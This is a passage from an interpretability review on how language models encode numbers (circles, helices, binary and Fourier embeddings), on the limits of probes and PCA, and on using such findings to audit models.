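FoNE's multiplication result is much lower than the 98.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported, but they used factors of at most four digits. Circles therefore make multiplication harder to learn, but not impossible. xVal had to fit 29 orders of magnitude between −5 and 5, so it could rarely reproduce a number exactly. It also did poorly at choosing an interval, a task where the answer is a letter and guessing is right about 24% of the time.

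The binary layout only partly explains BitTokens' success. Kreitner and colleagues gave the networks easy problems first, and without this ordering BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.99 to 0.39, below the 0.48 scored with one token per digit. (The score is roughly the share of digits that are right before the first error.) The network also receives each number's reciprocal, which ordinary code computes beforehand, so the network does only part of the division itself. Without the reciprocal, the division score fell from 0.995 to 0.35.

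BitTokens also did worse at averaging a list of numbers, scoring 0.53 against 0.97 for one token per digit. A model that writes its answer digit by digit runs through all its layers for each digit, while a model using BitTokens must produce the whole answer in one pass.

Unlike most layouts that networks learn, the binary code doesn't always place neighbouring numbers close together. Leaving aside the reciprocals, the codes for 7 and 8 differ in four bits, while those for 7 and 3 differ in two. The networks still found the largest or smallest number almost every time. An embedding can therefore support accurate comparisons without placing similar values close together, although later layers may rearrange the numbers.

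### Use in larger systems

Newer designs combine several of these ideas. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) sums Fourier features with periods from 0.001 to 10¹², a term for the logarithm of the number's size, and a term for its sign. This resembles the helix, but with size on a logarithmic scale. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses Fourier features to represent prices in a recommender system built on a language model.

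The eight large models from 2025 that Kreitner and colleagues tested all represented numbers with ordinary tokens of one or more digits. They could compensate by writing out their reasoning. GPT-5 solved 97.8% of the multiplication problems when it used an average of 8,749 tokens on each, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Encoding each number as a single token could greatly reduce the need for this written reasoning. But developers would need a reliable way to recognise numbers in text, handle different notations and choose the right precision for each answer to use such a code in a large general model.

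### Training a model towards ideal circles

Todd and colleagues tried to improve the layout of numbers in a model that had already learned to use them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B month questions like those Feucht and colleagues had used, with offsets of up to 95 months. Since the model answers these by adding the month's number and the offset on circles with decimal periods, they trained it to place both numbers more exactly on those circles.

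They left the model's own weights unchanged and added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the MLP in layer 4. They measured the layout at the last token in layer 18, in eight subspaces: one for each combination of the two quantities with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For each subspace, the main part of the training loss was

average over values v of ‖m(v) − g(v)‖² / r²,

where m(v) is the average position of all questions with the value v, g(v) is its ideal position and r² is the original variance of the averages. A second term controlled how widely the individual questions scattered around their averages. The training required the month and offset in each question but never the right answer.

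For comparison, the researchers trained another adapter in the ordinary way, on the correct answers. They trained both adapters only on questions where the month's number and the offset added up to at most 24.

| Sum of month and offset | Original model | Trained on circles | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 | 79.0% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 66.9% | 78.0% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 67.9% | 58.6% |
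| All | 36.3% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

These figures come from the best settings for each method. When the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8% overall. The two therefore perform about equally well, which is still surprising because one of them never uses the answers.

The choice of directions and targets mattered. Replacing the fitted planes with random ones gave an accuracy of 28.4%, and shuffling the targets among the values gave 10.2%, both worse than the original model. Two other targets improved on the original model. Spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, and spreading out the model's own imperfect layout in the same planes gave 61.9%.

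Training only the subspaces with period 2, which separate odd numbers from even ones, gave 63.0%. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require a circular layout, although the full set of circles added about 10 percentage points.

### An ideal helix for line breaks

Todd and colleagues also trained Llama to break lines better, using an ideal helix for the character count at layer 5, whose circle had a period of 155 characters. They trained on lines of 20 to 150 characters and tested on widths of up to 300.

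The average distance from the right place fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training on the correct text reduced it to 4.6. When the prompt contained at least five earlier lines to infer the width from, the two methods' average distances differed by only about 0.4 characters.

The shape of the helix contributed little to this improvement. Training a linear probe's output to match the character count, without targeting any particular shape, reduced the error to 7.9. A closer fit to the ideal helix didn't guarantee better line breaks either. The ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the original model's activations in the subspace, 93% after training on the helix and 73% after training on the text, but the model trained on the text had the lowest error. Training on the helix also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%. The month training had no such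 side effect.

### Copying the improved layout back

If the tidier circles directly caused the better answers about months, copying them into the original model should improve its answers too. Todd and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each question, they replaced the original model's positions in the eight trained subspaces with those of the model trained on circles. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as when they patched random directions.

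They then patched the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most, which raised accuracy to 68.9% and recovered 88% of the gain from training. To find out what these directions encoded, the researchers replaced each question's values along them with the average for all questions with the same sum. Accuracy was still 60.5%, but it was only 22.2% when they used the average for all questions with the same offset. The directions therefore mostly encode the sum, which the researchers hadn't trained directly.

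The timing of the patch may explain this. Llama adds the month and the offset in the MLP of layer 18, and the patched activation already contained the sum, so clearer copies of the month and offset probably came too late to affect it. But training can change the layers before the addition. To place the month and offset correctly in layer 18, the adapter may have made them clearer in those earlier layers too, which would improve the sum. Researchers could test this by patching the two sets of circles just before the MLP.

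On this explanation, the circles in layer 18 are a useful training target because they reflect how well the earlier layers represent the inputs, even if the model no longer needs the circles at that point. Training on answers also sharpened the decimal circles, and copying the sharpened circles from that model into the original had almost no effect either.

In the line-breaking task, copying the improved helix reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Timing is less likely to explain this small improvement, because the model still needs the character count after layer 5. Patching the 16 most changed directions raised the error to 16.1, and patching even 1,024 of the 4,096 directions reduced it only to 9.3. The useful changes were therefore spread over much more of the activation than the helix occupied.

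The trained helix may also have been in directions that the original model hardly used. The researchers had chosen these directions with probes, and removing them had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. By contrast, removing the top three principal components of the character count raised the error at that width from 7.6 to 22.5. But training the model to form an ideal helix in those components, which the original model relied on more, only reduced the average error from 13.5 to 13.2.

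## What does finding a shape allow a researcher to conclude?

Todd and colleagues' results show that a layout can become tidier as a model's answers improve without directly causing the improvement. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that a sentence such as "the model represents this digit on a circle" tends to run together:

- Decodability: a probe can read the value from the activations.
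- Shape: the activations for different values form a particular shape.
- Ownership: the shape belongs to that value and not to a related one.
- Causal use: the model's output depends on the shape.

Their example is 23 × 17 = 391. The answer ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, and the same 21 determines the carry, 2. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by reading the product 21, even if the model had no separate representation of the 1. If the products of the units digits lay on a circle with period 10, the last digits would appear to lie on a circle too.

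### Four tests on the same activations

Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B addition and multiplication problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the problems that each model answered correctly and took activations from five layers at the equals sign, just before the answer. They tested 108 quantities, including digits, carries, column sums and simple properties such as parity, at each layer of each model, for a total of 1,620 cases. They repeated the analysis with two kinds of altered activations, and the later counts pool all three versions.

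To test decodability, the researchers averaged the activations for each value of a quantity. They then kept the directions along which these averages differed more than in 99% of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels. In the unaltered activations, 89% of the 1,620 cases passed. Of the other 175, 155 had too little data to test and only 20 failed. However, passing is not very informative, because the directions for most pairs of quantities were closer together than chance would predict.

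Within these directions, Kumar and colleagues compared six shapes with a smooth cubic curve. For each shape, they modelled the position z of a problem with value v as

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise,

where φ(v) lists the shape's coordinates, such as a cosine and a sine for a circle, and W rotates and stretches the shape to fit. They scored a shape by the probability of the data averaged over all possible W, which penalises unnecessary flexibility. To count, a shape had to beat the cubic curve by a factor of about 150, or 5 on a natural logarithmic scale. The winner in all 338 of the clearest comparisons was either a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value.

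This is weaker evidence for ribbons than it seems. The only ordinary helix in the comparison had a single period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four, so the ribbon may have fit better because it approximated some of the missing waves. The threshold is also easy to pass, because the logarithms are summed over problems and dimensions. An average advantage of 0.01 per problem and dimension, over 8,415 problems and nine dimensions, adds up to 757.

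For ownership, the researchers listed related quantities in advance for 46 of the 108. They removed the directions of these related quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. If g is the shape's lead over the cubic curve before the removal and g′ its lead afterwards, they call the shape owned when

Δ = g − g′ < 0,

which means that the lead has to grow. Otherwise they call it inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned.

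The last test replaced the part of the activation in the shape's directions with its average. A shape passed if the resulting change in the right answer's score differed by at least 0.5 from the change caused by the same operation in random directions. Removing all the directions a probe had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points.

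| Kind of quantity | Shapes tested | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller operand, and differences | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Running sums, including carries | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the operands | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| Whole operands | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of the operands | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
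| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,330 | 253 | 46 |

Only 46 of the 1,330 shapes passed every test, which is roughly the number to expect when several demanding thresholds are combined. About 32% met the stricter standard for shape that the final count required, 19% were owned, and 42% affected the output. If these results were independent, about 33 shapes would pass every test.

### Is ownership too strict?

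Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases, so a model can still use a shape that is inherited. For example, the shape for the last digit of a product was inherited in all 30 cases that could be classified, but its directions passed the test of causal use on average in GPT-J and Pythia.

The rule for ownership can also give odd results. If removing the related quantities reduces a shape's lead from 10,000 to 9,000, the shape counts as inherited, although it still fits far better than the cubic curve. A shape in directions that no related quantity shares would keep exactly the same lead and also count as inherited, though no lead stayed exactly the same in the cases tested. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is strict and that the removal can delete directions that belong to the quantity itself. A shape can also wrongly count as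 owned if the list leaves out a related quantity.

The rule can hardly avoid attributing the directions for a product's last digit to the product itself. The products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for "ends in 1" is a weighted average of the activations for these three products. Removing the products' directions therefore removes the digit's directions as well. This would happen even if the model computed the last digit separately and placed it on its own circle. The products 21 and 24 have different last digits, so their averages would differ along that circle, and the method would treat its directions as belonging to the products. The same problem affects the carry from the units column, which helps to explain why none of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries was attributed to the digits or carries themselves.

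A verdict of "owned" is more informative. In layer 20 of GPT-J, the sum of the two tens digits (2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17) formed a ribbon. Removing the two digits' directions raised the ribbon's lead from 29,580 to 55,758. It would have left nothing if the model had only stored the digits side by side, so the model had combined them. Removing the ribbon's own directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points.

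The interventions show only that the output depends on those directions. They replaced whatever the directions contained, without moving activations along the ribbon, so they don't show that the model uses the ribbon as a curve.

### Curves that come from order alone

A curved plot can also mislead because almost any ordered data can produce one. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between each pair of members by how often the two disagreed, then mapped those distances using multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

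To explain this, the researchers assumed that members are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. They converted the distance d between two members to 1 − e^(−d), which is almost equal to d for close neighbours but grows more slowly for distant pairs. The first two coordinates of a member at x are then approximately proportional to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)):

| Position on the line | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
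|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −0.97 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Second coordinate | −1.00 | −0.03 | 1.00 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

The first coordinate mostly follows the order, while the second rises until the middle of the sequence and then falls, so the line becomes an arch. The arch reflects a real order, but its top doesn't mark a special point in the sequence.

PCA only rotates the data before dropping dimensions, so it doesn't bend anything. If activations form an arch, items far apart in the sequence really are closer together than they would be on a straight line. But a random walk has the same property. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each random step is almost perpendicular to the others, so 100 steps take you only about ten times as far as one. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 steps in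 10,000 dimensions, and the principal components closely matched the predicted cosine waves. An arch is therefore good evidence that the items are ordered, but it is poor evidence that the curve serves some purpose in the network.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's work on phantom oscillations, which showed that PCA produces waves from signals that merely change smoothly, or that have the same form but start at different times. It also shows that very different datasets can have identical principal components, using the examples of a single cloud of points, a set of separate clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

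Some patterns are harder to explain by smoothness alone. The ends of a random walk are usually far apart, so a random walk doesn't explain why December lies next to January. Phantom waves appear in order from slow to fast, so a fast wave among the first components needs another explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses this kind of argument for its embeddings of proton numbers, whose first two components separate even numbers from odd ones. Even then, a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a probe can separate the remainders.

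With few items, the right order can also arise by chance. Seven days can be placed around a circle in 5,040 ways, and 14 of them match the calendar, since the week can start at any point and run either way. A random arrangement therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of putting the days in the right order. A researcher who made 50 independent attempts with different layers and components would have a 13% chance of finding at least one match. Four seasons would be in the right order a third of the time, but twelve months only once in about 20 million random arrangements.

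A researcher can compare the layout with the model's behaviour. *Context Is King* (2026) did this for orders that a prompt imposes on familiar concepts. Across eight models, those with a clearer ring tended to be better at naming neighbouring items (rank correlation 0.83). However, more capable models might do better on both measures without one causing the other.

### What the controls rule out

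*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) fits a probe to shuffled labels, which tests only whether the activations are related to the labels at all. A random walk would pass a similar test for order, because its points are in order. To test whether a bend or wave is meaningful, researchers need to compare it with an alternative that lacks that feature, such as Kumar and colleagues' cubic curve.

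A control can also destroy more than the property being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how far the main directions in different model families overlap. The overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words. According to the paper, shuffling removes too much, so this comparison makes shared structure look universal. Measurements can mislead even before a control is applied. The average embedding had dominated the similarities, and agreement between models rose from 0.498 to 0.885 when the researchers subtracted it.

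Testing a probe on values left out of its training data guards against memorisation. Suppose a researcher has one average activation for each of 100 numbers, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe can normally fit any 100 labels perfectly, including random ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) calls such a fit "vacuous" and leaves out all prompts with certain counts when fitting its probes. Leaving out individual prompts would be a weaker test, because the probe would still be fitted to other prompts with the same count.

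Researchers can also check whether related quantities alone would explain a probe's success. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studied a network that reads sequences of moves, some of which undo others. A probe for the number of forward moves might only be reading the net position, which tends to be higher after more forward moves. To test this, the researchers used a simple formula to predict the counts from the true position and the current move, without the network's activations. The activations gave better predictions, so they contained more than the formula could supply. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out a nonlinear code for position or show that the network uses the counts to produce its output.

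Researchers who intervene on a shape usually use a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as a control. But five random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.12% of an activation's variance on average, so changing them barely disturbs the model. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their control matches the number of dimensions but not the variance. A stricter control would use directions with as much variance as the shape but no known connection to the quantity.

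### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were always right when both numbers used the same notation, but did much worse when the notations differed. A linear probe at the end of the question usually identified the larger number.

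| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
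| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The comparison between the probe and the models' answers is uneven, because the probe trained on many labelled questions, while each model saw one example in its prompt. This weakens the case for what the title suggests, that the models encode the answer but can't state it. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, so they were hardly doing the task. Fine-tuning raised the answers' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Also training the models to produce activations that a probe could read raised it to 95%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse.

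The probe may also do part of the computation itself. If an activation holds the logarithms of both numbers along separate directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the result shows which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues found almost this in Qwen2.5-7B. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A linear probe can get the answer there before the model has compared the numbers. MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare them within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results.

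Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models had already made the comparison. In four of the seven models, the probe for the larger number was much more accurate on pairs of close numbers than a probe for their ratio. They didn't change the activations while the models answered, so they can't say whether the models used this information.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) looks for such a gap by keeping a model's final activation fixed and converting it to token scores with the output layer from another point in training. If the answer improves, the activation already contained the needed information, and the original output layer failed to decode it.

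*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found that when Gemma 2 2B does addition, its activations contain both the model's answer and information about the correct one. The study used 800 sums of three-digit numbers, half of which the model got wrong. In the late layers, one set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the correct first digit, each with over 90% accuracy. A probe that read only the model's answer would have been right about the correct digit roughly half the time.

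Sun and colleagues also considered whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Other probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly in layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only much later. If the probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available, so they probably did not do the whole sum. The researchers accept that the probes may have cleaned up a partial result.

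A model may have information that a linear probe fails to recover. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, when there were more items than a model could reliably count, no probe recovered the exact number more than 11% of the time, but the model's own answers were more exact.

### Using internals to audit a model

The best case for auditing a model by its activations is that some uses don't require a full explanation. Sun and colleagues combined their probes into detectors that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether Gemma's answer would be right. Probes trained on plain sums still worked more than 80% of the time on the steps of word problems. When the researchers used the detectors to choose which steps the model should retry, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any right ones wrong. For this use, it doesn't matter whether the correct digit has its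 own circle, as long as the detectors work on new problems.

Optimists can also point to interventions. Bhalla and colleagues steered a model between the average activations for weekdays and concluded from the change in its behaviour that the curves aren't mere artefacts. Kumar and colleagues' shape directions had 61% of the effect on accuracy that the probe directions had, with far fewer dimensions. When a layout passes tests like these, a researcher has evidence that changing these directions changes the output in a known way, for the kind of prompt, layer and position tested. An auditor could use that to predict or correct some of the model's mistakes.

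Sceptics have a stronger argument when an auditor wants reassurance that a model is not using certain information. A failed probe or an intervention without effect isn't enough, since the information may exist in another form. Kumar and colleagues point out that showing a layout is necessary would require removing every form in which the model represents the quantity, which none of these methods can guarantee. A method for detecting errors can be useful if it catches many of them, but a method for showing that a model doesn't use some information has to rule out every way the model could use it.

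Months are also unusually easy to study, because researchers know all twelve values, their order, the right answer to every question and which shape to look for. They can therefore label thousands of prompts automatically. Karkada and colleagues found the same shape in simple word embeddings. Much of the layout therefore comes from the text, and a model can have the circle without using it to add months. An auditor may want to know whether a model is concealing something or suspects that it is being tested. These states have no agreed scale, and labelling examples requires judging the thing the auditor wants to measure. It would also be difficult to list the related quantities to remove, as Kumar and colleagues did using the rules of written arithmetic.

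Most of the evidence also comes from small open models. Kumar and colleagues studied models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, and Yuchi and colleagues could test GPT-4.1's answers but not its activations. GPT-4.1 got 94% of the comparisons right, so the large gap between probes and answers in the small models may not appear in stronger ones. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the strongest models of 2026 either, because the developers don't release the weights. The developers can, as Anthropic did when it studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

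Layouts that come from text statistics are likely to carry over to larger models, since different model families already share them. Larger models may also have others, such as the remainders after division by 7 in DeepSeek-V3. How a model uses a layout is harder to extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues studied answers that consist of a single token, but the strongest models can write out their reasoning and pass intermediate results through the text. A test at one equals sign would miss most of a calculation done this way.

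A developer could learn more by running all four tests on models of different sizes from the same family, with and without written reasoning. If the same directions affected the answers at every size, the developer would have more reason to expect the results to hold for the largest models.
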